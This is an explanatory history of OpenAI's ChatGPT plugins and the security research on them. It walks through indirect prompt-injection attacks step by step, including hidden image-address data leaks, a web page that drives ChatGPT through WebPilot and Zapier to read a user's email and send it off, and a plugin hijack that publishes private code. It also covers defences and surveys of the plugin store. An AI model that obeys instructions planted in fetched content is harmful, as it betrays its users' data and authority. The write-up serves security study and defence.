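# ChatGPT plugins (2023–2024): OpenAI's third-party tool store and its prompt-injection risks

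## March 2023: what ChatGPT plugins were and how they worked

ChatGPT plugins were outside web services that OpenAI's chatbot could call during a conversation, for instance to search for flights, query a database or read a user's email. OpenAI announced them on 23 March 2023, opened them to paying subscribers that May and shut them down on 9 April 2024. It replaced them with custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up with particular instructions, files and tools. Plugins gave security researchers an early chance to study a widely used chatbot that could both read text written by strangers and act on its user's accounts.

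ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. OpenAI described two limits of such models in its launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). They could draw only on their training data, which might be out of date and was the same for every user, and they could only output text. ChatGPT could write instructions for booking a table, for example, but another program had to carry them out. OpenAI intended plugins to address both limits by fetching information too recent or too personal to be in the training data and by taking limited actions at a user's request.

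At launch OpenAI used the word "plugin" for its own tools as well as other companies'. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users could choose between three experimental models: one that browsed the web, one that ran Python code and one that called third-party plugins. OpenAI ran the browser and the code tool itself, while third-party plugins ran on their developers' servers. The first third-party plugins came from twelve partners: Expedia, FiscalNote, Instacart, Kayak, Klarna, Milo, OpenTable, Shopify, Slack, Speak, Wolfram and Zapier. Most of these sold something a person might ask a chatbot for, such as a hotel room or a grocery delivery, but Zapier's business is connecting other companies' applications, including email.

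OpenAI first offered plugins through a waitlist, to a small number of developers and subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid plan. It said it wanted to study real use and safety problems before expanding access. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote on launch day that the feature could wipe out or create a thousand startups.

On 12 May 2023 OpenAI began rolling out web browsing and third-party plugins to all Plus subscribers, who could switch them on in a settings panel. It expected the rollout to take a week. To use plugins, a subscriber chose "Plugins" from the menu of models, opened the Plugin Store and installed the ones they wanted. *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification* (Rickard, 2023) notes that a conversation could use three plugins at once. The code tool began reaching Plus subscribers on 6 July.

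### How a plugin call worked

To offer a plugin, a developer needed an API (a set of requests that a service accepts from other programs) and two files describing it. The first, a short manifest, contained the plugin's name, a contact address, the login method and two descriptions, one for the user and one for the model. The second, the API specification, listed each endpoint (an address that accepts one type of request) and the data it expected.

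*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reproduces simplified versions of both files for the travel search company Kayak, as they stood on 6 June 2023. Kayak used the same one-sentence description for the model and for users, offering to search flights, places to stay and rental cars, or to suggest destinations within a budget. In the specification, one endpoint handled flight searches and had the summary "Search flights on a flight route for certain dates". One of its fields was the flight's origin, with a note in plain English that Kayak would approximate it if the request left it out.

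A user looking for a flight from Chicago to Lisbon would set off the following sequence:

1. The user enables Kayak's plugin.
2. ChatGPT's software puts the description for the model, together with the endpoints, into the text that the model reads. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the developer-forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, describes this as a message "invisible to end users".
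3. The user types the request.
4. The model judges from the description whether the request calls for Kayak. If it does, the model picks the endpoint whose summary fits and fills in the fields: Chicago as the origin, Lisbon as the destination, and the dates.
5. ChatGPT's software sends the request to Kayak's server, sometimes with details that the user never typed, such as the user's country and state.
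6. Kayak's server runs the search and sends back the results.
7. The model reads the results and writes an answer, or calls another plugin first if the task needs one.

Step four differs from ordinary software, where a programmer normally specifies exactly when one program calls another and what the call contains. A plugin developer instead wrote a description in English, and the model worked out when to call the plugin and what to send. Willison built a plugin for his database tool Datasette within a day of the launch, and his account, *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data hosted in Datasette* (2023), includes the full text he wrote for it. Users saw one short line, while the model received a paragraph of instructions about which database commands to use. The instructions repeated one prohibition because ChatGPT had kept trying a command that Datasette does not accept.

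It worked surprisingly well. When Willison asked for the most popular Datasette plugins, ChatGPT wrote a correct database query, received five rows of raw data and turned them into a readable reply. Clicking a small arrow beside the answer showed the exact call. But ChatGPT also invented some answers after looking up the real ones. Willison suspected that long query results exceeded the amount of text the model could take in, so it made up the rest. He could only guess, because OpenAI had published nothing about how ChatGPT handled plugins internally.

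The plugin from Wolfram, the company behind the question-answering engine Wolfram|Alpha and the programming language Wolfram Language, shows how much a plugin could add to ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!*, the company's founder, Stephen Wolfram (2023), explains that ChatGPT could use the plugin in two ways. It could send a question in ordinary English to Wolfram|Alpha, which tolerates loose phrasing, or send code in Wolfram Language, which is more powerful but has to be exactly right. Either way, ChatGPT gained computation, curated data, charts and live information. In January 2023 it had given the wrong distance from Tokyo to Chicago and made up figures for livestock populations, but with the plugin it got both right. When asked to compare the temperatures in Timbuktu and New York, it called the plugin twice, once for each city.

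ChatGPT could also correct itself. When a question about the size of Mercury returned a result for the wrong Mercury, ChatGPT queried the plugin again. If its code produced errors, it could rewrite the code and rerun it. These examples come from Wolfram, a partner showcasing its own plugin, but the company also reported problems. The same question could produce a better or worse result on another try. ChatGPT sometimes failed to use the plugin when it could have helped, until the user typed "Use Wolfram". Wolfram put some of its instructions to the model in capital letters, but ChatGPT still sometimes failed to follow them. Wolfram advised users to check what ChatGPT had sent to the plugin and what the plugin had returned.

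### One shared context, and prompt injection

Wolfram also mentions in passing that Wolfram|Alpha's replies came back as text for ChatGPT to read, and that this text effectively served as an additional prompt. This feature of the design caused most of the later trouble.

A model's context is all the text it reads before it answers. In a ChatGPT conversation with plugins, a single context held OpenAI's instructions, everything the user had typed, the description of every enabled plugin and whatever those plugins had sent back. Iqbal and colleagues observe that sharing a context let plugins work well together but also exposed what a user did with one plugin to the others.

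The people behind these texts had very different authority over the model. OpenAI and the user had the right to give it orders. Kayak had the right to explain how its flight search worked, and perhaps to ask for dates in a certain format, but whoever wrote a hotel listing in Kayak's results should have had no say in what the model did. Yet the listing would reach the model in the same form as the user's request, as words in the context, and a model that works by continuing text can follow an instruction from any source.

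Prompt injection exploits this. It happens when a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. When the model fetches that text from somewhere, such as a web page, a document or an email, researchers call it indirect prompt injection. Iqbal and colleagues identify two ways to inject commands through a plugin. A developer could hide them in the plugin's description, which enters the context before the user has asked for anything. The plugin's reply could also contain commands or link to a web address that does. When commands arrive through a reply, the plugin's developer may be honest and only passing on text that someone else wrote.

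This is hard to fix by banning instructions from plugins, because the system depended on them. Willison's database advice and Wolfram's text in capital letters were both instructions. So was the pushier line in Expedia's description to use Expedia for every travel question. A filter would have to distinguish legitimate instructions from illegitimate ones, and whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the user wants.

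The damage an injected instruction could do depended on what the plugins could reach. A flight search plugin gave an attacker little to exploit, but developers could also have users log in, either on the developer's own page or through OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing their password. OAuth protects the password, but it doesn't establish whether a particular request reflects what the user wanted or was prompted by a sentence on a web page. Once someone had connected a mailbox, ChatGPT could act on it with that person's authority. By May 2023, Willison reported, a researcher had used a web page to make ChatGPT fetch a user's email and send it away.

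### Browsing, code interpreter and retrieval

OpenAI put tighter limits on its own tools. The browsing plugin used a text-only browser that could make only GET requests, the type a browser sends to fetch a page. It could not submit forms, which ruled out most purchases and account changes. It found pages through Microsoft's Bing search service, relied on Bing's filtering of unreliable or objectionable material, followed websites' instructions for automated visitors and cited the pages it had used. It also ran on a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said that allowing only GET requests reduced some risks without eliminating them. A GET request can still leak private information, because it sends a web address to whoever runs the site and the address can contain that information. The restriction also does not affect what a page can put into the model's context.

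The code interpreter, by contrast, could run any Python program the model wrote, but only inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, with no internet connection. Users could upload files and download the results. Its session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit, so later steps could build on earlier ones. OpenAI recommended it for mathematics, analysing and charting data, and converting files between formats. OpenAI acknowledged that cutting off the internet made the tool less useful, but called this the right initial trade-off. It presented third-party plugins as the "safety-first method" for connecting to the outside world.

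That description is odd given how the plugins were designed. The code interpreter could affect very little outside its sandbox, while a third-party plugin ran on an outside developer's server and could send messages or place orders.

OpenAI also released the code for a retrieval plugin, which developers could run themselves to let ChatGPT search their own files, notes and emails. The plugin stored documents as lists of numbers representing their meaning, found the passages closest to a question and added the best ones to the conversation. OpenAI reasoned that the plugin had no external effects because it only searched, and that the main concerns were privacy and permission to use the data. This is true of the plugin on its own, but a collection of emails contains text by anyone who has written to its owner. If other plugins are enabled in the same conversation, a retrieved email could influence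 how ChatGPT uses them.

### What OpenAI's red-teaming found

OpenAI said that its staff and outside collaborators had red-teamed plugins before launch, deliberately attacking them to find flaws. It reported in one sentence that, according to the testers, a plugin without safeguards could send spam or scam emails, get around safety rules, misuse the data it received and carry out advanced forms of prompt injection. OpenAI therefore knew about prompt injection before any subscriber had installed a plugin. Its sentence doesn't identify the attacker in each case, which matters because a malicious developer, a malicious user and an outsider who controls a web page call for different defences.

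OpenAI said the findings had led it to restrict risky plugin behaviour, make it clearer to users when and how a plugin was operating, and release plugins gradually. The box that let Willison and Wolfram inspect each call fits the second aim. Iqbal and colleagues collected the more specific rules from OpenAI's documentation and policies. Plugins had to use encrypted connections, communicate only with their own root domain, and authenticate users before acting on their behalf. The identifiers OpenAI passed to plugins expired within a day. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them and said it would remove any that changed afterwards. The three researchers considered these measures a step in the right direction but not enough, and doubted that OpenAI fully enforced them.

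The OpenAI rule most relevant to prompt injection required a user confirmation step for POST requests, which submit data to a server. But according to the documentation quoted in *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, developers had to build that step. The type of request also did not reliably indicate how dangerous it was. Kayak's flight search used a POST request even though it changes nothing, while a GET request can send private data to an outsider.

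Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how well the safeguards worked against the attacks its testers had found. The launch post gives no example of an attack, no number of testers and no success rate from before or after the fixes. OpenAI had disclosed more about the underlying model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a system card, a document on a model's risks and the measures taken against them. According to the card, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually involved more than 50. "Interactions with other systems" was one of the risks they explored. But the card analyses two versions of GPT-4, and the safety of a plugin store depends on more than the model.

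Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI’s red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of those experts for the Financial Times and found that they shared a concern about connecting language models to outside sources through plugins. One tester, a chemical engineer, had given GPT-4 access to reference material during the tests and concluded that such tools would speed up chemistry in general, including dangerous chemistry. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, worried about people dropping "out of the loop" and asked what would happen if a chatbot could post private information or get into a bank account. OpenAI replied that it had tested plugins before launch. The interviews are good evidence of what informed people feared in April 2023, but they contain no results from tests of the finished product.

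OpenAI does not seem to have published more about its red-teaming of plugins later. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2024) lists the launches for which the company had published red-teaming details: the image generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, and the models GPT-4, GPT-4V, GPT-4o and o1. Plugins are not on the list, although the paper recommends testing tool use and gives purchases and financial transactions as examples. The paper also suggests what a developer might disclose about such an exercise, including which version of the system the testers had, when they had it and their backgrounds. OpenAI published none of these three details for plugins.

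## March to December 2023: prompt-injection warnings and working attacks

OpenAI had published no example of an attack on plugins, but outside researchers built their own within two months of the launch.

### Why tools made prompt injection dangerous

In early 2023, most demonstrations of prompt injection were jokes. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) gave a typical example in which he told a translation program built on GPT-3 to talk like a pirate, and it did. He argued that tricking a program does little harm if only the person who typed the request sees the output. The danger begins when the model can use tools, because a hijacked model with access to a mailbox can forward the mail and then delete it.

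Willison's example was a prototype assistant that searched its owner's email and sent replies on spoken instructions. Anyone could email the owner instructions for the assistant to forward the most interesting mail to an outside address. The assistant would read those instructions while summarizing the inbox, and by default nothing would stop it from following them.

Willison tried part of such an attack with his own Datasette plugin. He asked ChatGPT to look up some user records, put them into a web address on another site and print the address, and ChatGPT did so. The test shows only that ChatGPT would carry out the later steps of a data theft. Willison typed the request himself, so it doesn't show that a stranger's text could take control.

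As an example of the takeover, Willison pointed to an experiment on Microsoft's Bing Chat by Kai Greshake and colleagues, who coined the term "indirect prompt injection". They hid instructions in a web page as invisible text. Bing Chat read the page, tried to get the user to reveal their real name and offered a link containing the name. Greshake's team argued in *Not what you’ve signed up for* (2023) that companies were rushing to connect language models to other software, including through ChatGPT plugins, without adequate guardrails or safety evaluations.

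Willison worried most about the growing number of possible plugin combinations. Because plugins shared a context, an email that ChatGPT read through one plugin could set off a database query through another. He noted that OpenAI kept its own browser and code interpreter separate from the other plugins, and guessed that it did so to prevent this kind of interaction. The separation didn't help much, because users could still enable WebPilot, a third-party plugin that read web pages, alongside a plugin that read their email.

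Willison didn't expect filters to solve the problem. Even if a filter stops 95% of injections, an attacker can keep trying until one gets through and then tell others what worked.

### The Dual LLM pattern

Eleven days later, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) asked what kind of assistant developers could safely build if models kept obeying hostile text. He proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. An ordinary program, which Willison called the controller, passes material between them.

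Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a label, such as VAR1. It tells the privileged model the label but doesn't show it the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the real email to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as VAR2.
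4. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user reads the summary.

A hostile email can still take over the quarantined model, but that model can only write a bad summary. It can't send or delete anything. Willison allowed one exception to the use of labels. If the quarantined model only chooses from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

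Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets raw text through to the privileged model removes the protection. The privileged model can't change its plan in response to an email's contents, which is much of what people want from an assistant. An attacker could still use a hostile summary to trick the user into copying private data and pasting it into the attacker's website.

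A hostile document could also make the quarantined model return a false value, such as the wrong email address, and the controller would then send a file there. Google DeepMind addressed this in 2025 with CaMeL. Willison explains that CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program and checks at each step where the data is allowed to go.

ChatGPT plugins had no such division. One model read the web pages and decided which plugins to call.

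### How data could leave a conversation

An attacker who has taken over a conversation still needs a way to get the data out. The attacker can have ChatGPT show the user a link containing the data, but this works only if the user clicks it. Researchers also found two routes that needed no click.

OpenAI's limit on its own browser had left the simpler route open, since fetching a page is itself a GET request. An attacker can have ChatGPT add private information to an address on the attacker's site and then open that address. The server receives the information with the request, whatever page it sends back. To block this, OpenAI would have had to control which addresses ChatGPT could open.

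The other route uses images. ChatGPT could include an image in an answer by writing the image's address, and the user's browser would load it automatically. In late March 2023, Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found that this address could also carry data. His *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes a web page that secretly adds instructions to any text a visitor copies from it. If the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT, the instructions make ChatGPT end its answer with a transparent, one-pixel-wide image whose address contains part of the conversation. They can also make it do this in every later answer. Because the user's browser requests the image, limits on ChatGPT's browsing tool have no effect.

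Samoilenko acknowledged that the same attack text could work once and fail the next time. He said it was fairly easy to extract the user's last message or a piece of code, but very difficult to extract passwords. A Tom's Hardware reporter later tried the image trick with plugins and with OpenAI's browser, and ChatGPT refused both times (*ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*).

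Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, discovered the image leak independently in early April. He showed that with plugins the user no longer had to paste anything, because WebPilot could fetch a page containing the instructions. His *Data Exfiltration via Images & Cross Plugin Request Forgery* shows a hostile page obtaining a dummy secret that the user had typed earlier in the chat. He reported the flaw to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. OpenAI eventually replied that displaying images this way was a feature and that it planned no changes.

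### From a web page to a mailbox

Rehberger also noticed that text returned by one plugin could make ChatGPT call another. When he had ChatGPT read a web page containing a request for flights, it started a search with Expedia's plugin.

The Tom's Hardware reporter reproduced this by adding a similar request to the end of a copy of one of the site's own articles. Asked for a summary, ChatGPT gave a correct one, then said the reporter had mentioned wanting to fly from Seattle to Hawaii and called Expedia without asking. The reporter had never mentioned such a trip; ChatGPT had treated the page's words as the user's. The plugin recommended flights but didn't book any, and the outlet warned that such injections might work half the time or less. It added that even a 10% success rate would suit a thief who could try the attack on many people.

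An unwanted flight search costs the user little, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with more power. He chose Zapier's, which could read a user's email, files and Slack messages once the user had granted access through OAuth. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* sets out the attack he staged in May 2023:

1. An attacker places instructions on a web page. The attacker doesn't have to own the page, only to control some of the text on it.
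2. The user asks ChatGPT to open the page with WebPilot.
3. WebPilot returns the text, and ChatGPT follows the instructions in it.
4. ChatGPT calls Zapier, retrieves the user's latest email and summarizes it.
5. ChatGPT adds the summary to a web address on the attacker's site.
6. ChatGPT has WebPilot open that address, which delivers the summary to the attacker.

Willison (2023) wrote on 19 May that this was the first working demonstration he had seen of private data leaving through ChatGPT plugins.

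The attack did not require a stolen password or a malicious plugin. WebPilot fetched pages as intended, and Zapier released the email to ChatGPT, which the user had authorized. OAuth could not prevent this because the authorization was genuine. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into using its own legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. Here, a few sentences on a web page were enough to make ChatGPT use its access to a mailbox that the attacker could not access.

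Web browsers have long had a similar problem called cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a command to another system that trusts the browser, such as the visitor's home router. Rehberger named the ChatGPT version cross-plugin request forgery. He later pointed out, in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, that it also endangers read-only requests. A browser normally hides the reply to a forged request from the page that caused it, so attackers mostly forge commands that change something. In ChatGPT, the reply entered the same context as the attacker's instructions, and ChatGPT could then send it on.

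Zapier quickly began requiring users to confirm the actions ChatGPT requested through its plugin. The confirmation had to come from the logged-in user, because a hostile page could contain instructions for ChatGPT to follow any approval link in the chat. This directly addressed the confused deputy problem, since Zapier no longer relied on ChatGPT to determine what the user wanted.

Requiring approval also made the plugin more tedious to use. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, Saif wrote that users had to go to Zapier's website and approve each request. Saif worked on another email plugin and was looking for a middle ground. One reply suggested looking at OpenAI's careers page, and another said that if there were an easy fix, somebody would already be using it. Willison had predicted in April that confirmation fatigue would be a problem, because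 people who have to approve everything learn to click "OK" as fast as they can.

### Chat with Code and the confirmation rule

OpenAI acknowledged the problem on 13 June 2023 in *Function calling and other API updates*, which mentions a proof of concept where untrusted data from a tool made the model do things the user had not intended. OpenAI advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask users for confirmation before actions with real-world effects, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase.

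Neither piece of advice fits Rehberger's attack very well. WebPilot could be trustworthy and still return a page that a criminal had written. His attack read one message and opened a web page, without sending an email, posting anything or buying anything.

To enter the plugin store, a plugin also had to get the user's confirmation before taking an action, with Zapier as the model to follow. Any plugin that acted in the world had to use OAuth. A forum member listed these criteria, among others, in a reply to Dariel in *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*. The confirmation rule could protect users only if OpenAI's reviewers checked that developers had followed it.

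For Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger downloaded the descriptions of all 445 plugins then in the store and found that 51 used OAuth. He took this as a sign that a plugin could probably act on someone's account or see their private data. These 51 deserved a closer look, but he tested only a few, so the count doesn't show how many were vulnerable. Among those he tested, he found several that a web page could misuse, some badly enough to expose personal data or run code on another machine.

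Rehberger's main example was Chat with Code, a plugin that connected ChatGPT to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to the developer's description, the plugin let ChatGPT decide which of GitHub's many functions to call. Rehberger showed that a hostile web page could use the plugin to make all of a user's private code repositories public. Because the plugin could publish the code directly, the attacker didn't need a hidden image or specially built web address to get it out.

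Rehberger wrote that he had contacted OpenAI at least four times about such flaws, with little response. He had also written to plugin developers, but some never answered and some contact pages no longer existed. He wanted OpenAI to build the protection into ChatGPT itself and proposed, among other things, that no plugin should be able to trigger another by default. This rule would have blocked the Zapier attack without relying on hundreds of developers to get their own safeguards right.

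A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue (a note about a bug or task) without being asked. The user had enabled Chat with Code and a plugin for reading web links. A few hours after the story reached the front page of the discussion site Hacker News, OpenAI removed Chat with Code for failing to ask for confirmation. The developer's page gives the reason as "too autonomous" and lists the plugin as awaiting an update. Rehberger noted that other vulnerable plugins stayed in the store.

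The Reddit case involved a real user, but it appears to have been an accident, and nothing seems to have been stolen. The attacks that Samoilenko, Rehberger and Tom's Hardware published were all demonstrations, and none of the three reported a theft from a real plugin user. This is only weak evidence that no theft took place, because a victim might easily miss an invisible image or an extra web request, and outside researchers couldn't search OpenAI's records for signs of theft.

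### The image leak and OpenAI's partial fix

The image leak remained open through the summer and autumn of 2023. Its main limitation was size, since long conversations are awkward to send in a web address. In September Rehberger got around this by combining the leak with plugins that created files. Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* describes how instructions on a hostile page made ChatGPT record the whole conversation with whichever suitable plugin the user had enabled. The plugin saved the result online and returned a link, which ChatGPT then leaked through an image address. Rehberger made this work with a document, a diagram and a narrated video with subtitles.

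The attack depended on two weaknesses that OpenAI already knew about. The company had declined to fix the image leak, and it still enforced its confirmation rule inconsistently. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft on 23 September and received only an automated reply.

OpenAI began to fix the image leak in December 2023. By then it had introduced custom GPTs, and SecurityWeek reported that Rehberger had built one that tried to trick users into giving up their email address and password, then sent both to an outside server. He still managed to take data from a consenting volunteer the day before the fix appeared.

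Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* explains that ChatGPT's web app now checked each image's address with an OpenAI service before loading it, and didn't load images whose addresses were flagged as unsafe. OpenAI did not disclose how the service classified addresses. Rehberger tried 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed, which was enough to spell out "hi" one letter at a time. This was slower and more conspicuous than sending a whole message at once. The check covered only the web app, and the iPhone app was still exposed to the original attack.

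Willison welcomed the fix but found it odd that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from outside sites. Microsoft had done roughly that for Bing Chat in May 2023, after Rehberger reported the same flaw there. OpenAI took about seven months longer than Microsoft and produced a weaker fix.

OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and later published a paper on it. According to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, ChatGPT can now freely open addresses that OpenAI's own web crawler has already found or that the user has typed. An address ChatGPT has just made up counts as unsafe because it might contain the user's data. An attacker can still leak a little information by assigning a letter to each of several known pages and having ChatGPT visit them in the order that spells it out. Rehberger points out that the check makes it harder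 for data to leave but does not stop ChatGPT from following a hostile page's instructions. It would not have prevented the attack on Chat with Code, where the plugin itself made the private code public.

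## June 2023 to April 2024: what researchers found in the plugin store

Rehberger had tested only a few of the store's plugins. To cover the rest, Iqbal and colleagues downloaded the manifests and API specifications of 268 plugins on 6 June 2023, later added a few more, and studied them until the end of July.

### What 268 plugins could do

The researchers started from a list of possible attacks, some taken from earlier work on browser extensions, phone apps and smart-home devices. They sorted the attacks by whether they occurred between a plugin and a user, a plugin and ChatGPT, or two plugins. The list also includes OpenAI as a possible attacker, since it could itself answer a request that the user had meant for a plugin.

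They then read each plugin's files by hand, noting what it offered, which accounts it connected to and what data it collected. If an attack from the list looked possible, they installed the plugin and tried out the suspicious feature. They revised the list whenever they came across a new kind of attack or found that one could not work. These were the main counts:

| What a plugin had the potential to do | Number of plugins |
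|---|---|
| Manipulate users, for instance with slanted or false recommendations | 37 |
| Harvest users' data | 35 |
| Hijack a user's account on another service | 27 |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Hijack the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take over a user's machine | 2 |

The same plugin could count in several rows, and the counts cover only potential risks. Iqbal and colleagues attacked nobody and did not show that any developer was malicious. They stressed that a risk might come from a bug, carelessness or the lack of a safer way to build the plugin. For example, a plugin that manages someone's code on GitHub needs GitHub access that a dishonest developer could abuse. The figure of 27 is therefore closer to a count of plugins that users had to trust than of dangerous ones.

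PDF Exporter turned a ChatGPT conversation into a PDF, so it had to receive the conversation. In the researchers' test, the conversation included login credentials. The developer promised in its privacy policy not to collect personal information, but nothing in the API specification prevented the plugin from receiving it.

Another plugin, Magic, shows how data could spread without an attacker. Its developer had instructed ChatGPT not to ask for names or email addresses. The researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health problems, then asked it to arrange a trip. These details were already in the context, so ChatGPT passed all of them to Magic without needing to ask.

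### AMZPRO, Expedia and the server plugins

The researchers' example of a hijacked session is AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions. Its description for the model included an instruction always to reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but with AMZPRO enabled it answered an Urdu request in English and kept using English for the rest of the session, without ever calling the plugin. The published request was for an Amazon shoe listing, so it was at least related to the plugin's purpose. Still, the developer had changed how ChatGPT itself behaved, though the user had only enabled the plugin. Replying in English is fairly harmless, but an instruction to collect passwords would enter the context the same way. The researchers did not test whether ChatGPT would follow such an instruction.

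In its plugin description, Expedia told ChatGPT to use the plugin for every travel question, with "ALWAYS" and "ANY" in capitals. The researchers enabled it alongside the plugins of two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, and asked about travel. ChatGPT used Expedia's plugin without checking which company they preferred. They don't report a test without that instruction, so ChatGPT might have chosen Expedia anyway.

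Shopping plugins produced similar results. Lexi Shopper's description mentioned Amazon, and ChatGPT called the plugin for an Amazon request even when the user had told it not to use any third-party service. In another test, the researchers enabled plugins from Tira, a beauty shop, and Jio, an outside service that also offered Tira's products. When they asked to shop at Tira, ChatGPT sent the request to Jio.

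These descriptions could have this effect without being dishonest. Because ChatGPT relied on plugin descriptions, every developer had a reason to write pushy advertising copy. OpenAI's *App guidelines* for its current plugins now forbid descriptions that instruct the model to prefer one plugin over others.

AutoInfra1 and ChatSSHPlug, the two plugins in the table's last row, let ChatGPT manage a user's remote server. To use AutoInfra1, people had to add the developer's key to the list of keys their server accepted and then share the server's address. ChatSSHPlug required the server's password or private key. Either developer could then have logged in and taken over the machine without relying on clever wording. An honest developer would still have had to protect the credentials from theft. Iqbal and colleagues recommended that platforms support such plugins through OAuth or a similar method,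 so that users would not have to share credentials with developers.

### OpenAI's review and its reply

OpenAI's reviewers had let in plugins that broke the company's rules. PlaylistAI charged users, which OpenAI prohibited at the time. The store also had two pairs of plugins with identical files but different developers. Both plugins in one pair were called Upskillr, and the researchers could not tell whether the apparent copy was malicious because its server didn't respond.

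OpenAI also prohibited developers from putting instructions for ChatGPT in a plugin's replies. The developer of AI Agents openly included them in a field called "instructions". Even perfect enforcement would not have stopped Rehberger's attacks, because the rule applied to plugin developers and not to people who write hostile web pages.

According to Iqbal and colleagues, a single person reviewed all the published plugins for OpenAI. They cite a social media post about having to "personally test 100's" of plugins, which is weak evidence that nobody else helped. They considered submitting a deliberately suspect plugin to test OpenAI's review, but decided against it because real users might have installed it. The study therefore shows that bad plugins passed the review, but not how often OpenAI caught them.

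The researchers sent OpenAI their findings before publishing. OpenAI thanked them but concluded that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk and that OpenAI should take them seriously. OpenAI asked them to report problems with the model itself, such as made-up answers and ignored instructions, through a separate channel, and they did.

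OpenAI's reply may be defensible for a plugin like ChatSSHPlug, which endangered its users' servers but did not affect ChatGPT. It is harder to defend for AMZPRO, whose description changed ChatGPT's own behaviour. The researchers also informed the developers of the plugins they examined. At least one developer had already reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

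### A larger survey and a disputed leak

*Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system* (Ren, 2024), a master's thesis from the University of Queensland, covered many more plugins in less depth. Ren collected basic information on 1,033 plugins, then used scripts to look for their manifests by trying likely addresses on the website that hosted each plugin's legal information. The scripts found 373 manifests. For 518 plugins the addresses returned errors, and for another 104 they led to other pages.

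Ren treats the 373 manifests as leaks, which is hard to accept. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in a reply to hoolirashmi in *Can we have the plugin Manifest file at location like*, ChatGPT looked for the manifest at a fixed address on the developer's website and could not install the plugin without it. Developers who put the file there were following instructions. The contents were not secret either, since both Rehberger and Iqbal's team had downloaded the descriptions of every plugin in the store.

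Some manifests also contained a verification token, and Ren warns that an attacker could reuse it to imitate ChatGPT. But according to documentation quoted in a developer-forum thread, *Service level authentication*, developers gave OpenAI the secret itself when they installed the plugin. The token in the manifest was a separate requirement, so finding it did not reveal the secret. Still, Ren got data from eight plugins by supplying a valid token, so some developers may have set up their servers to accept the public one.

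In a more useful test, Ren contacted the plugins' servers directly, without going through ChatGPT. Of 345 plugins tested, 173 returned valid data. Much of this is unremarkable, since the manifests of 141 of them required no login, which Ren acknowledges is typical of an open API. Kayak's manifest required none, and there is little harm in a stranger looking up flights. But open access lets outsiders flood a server with requests, and it would be a serious mistake in a plugin that stored personal documents.

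The other 32 plugins are more troubling because they were supposed to require a token, yet 24 of them returned data even when the token was invalid. Their developers probably believed the login worked. Ren counts successful replies but doesn't grade how sensitive they were, so the number doesn't show how many plugins exposed private information. The thesis is also inconsistent about which login methods these 32 plugins used.

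Ren also found sloppiness and some gamesmanship in the manifests. Of the 373, 69 had mismatched names, descriptions or legal links. Seventeen plugins from the developer MixerBox shared one manifest, so the name the model was supposed to use to tell plugins apart was the same for a calculator and a PDF reader. The store listed plugins alphabetically, so the developer of "Digital Pet" renamed it "A Digital Pet" to move it up the list.

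Ren reported the problems to OpenAI and reran the same scripts around the time the plugins shut down in April 2024. The number of exposed manifests had fallen from 368 (373 elsewhere in the thesis) to 282. Plugins that answered without requiring a login had fallen from 141 to 89, and those that failed to enforce their login from 32 to 20. Ren presents these declines as security improvements that followed the report.

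A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was closing the store, so developers had good reason to switch off servers that nobody would use again. A script can get much the same result from an abandoned server as from a well-protected one, and Ren concedes that the scripts could not always establish why a request had failed. The manifests were also on the developers' own websites, where OpenAI could not remove them. Some developers may well have fixed their plugins, but the figures don't distinguish them from those who gave up.

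### Login flaws

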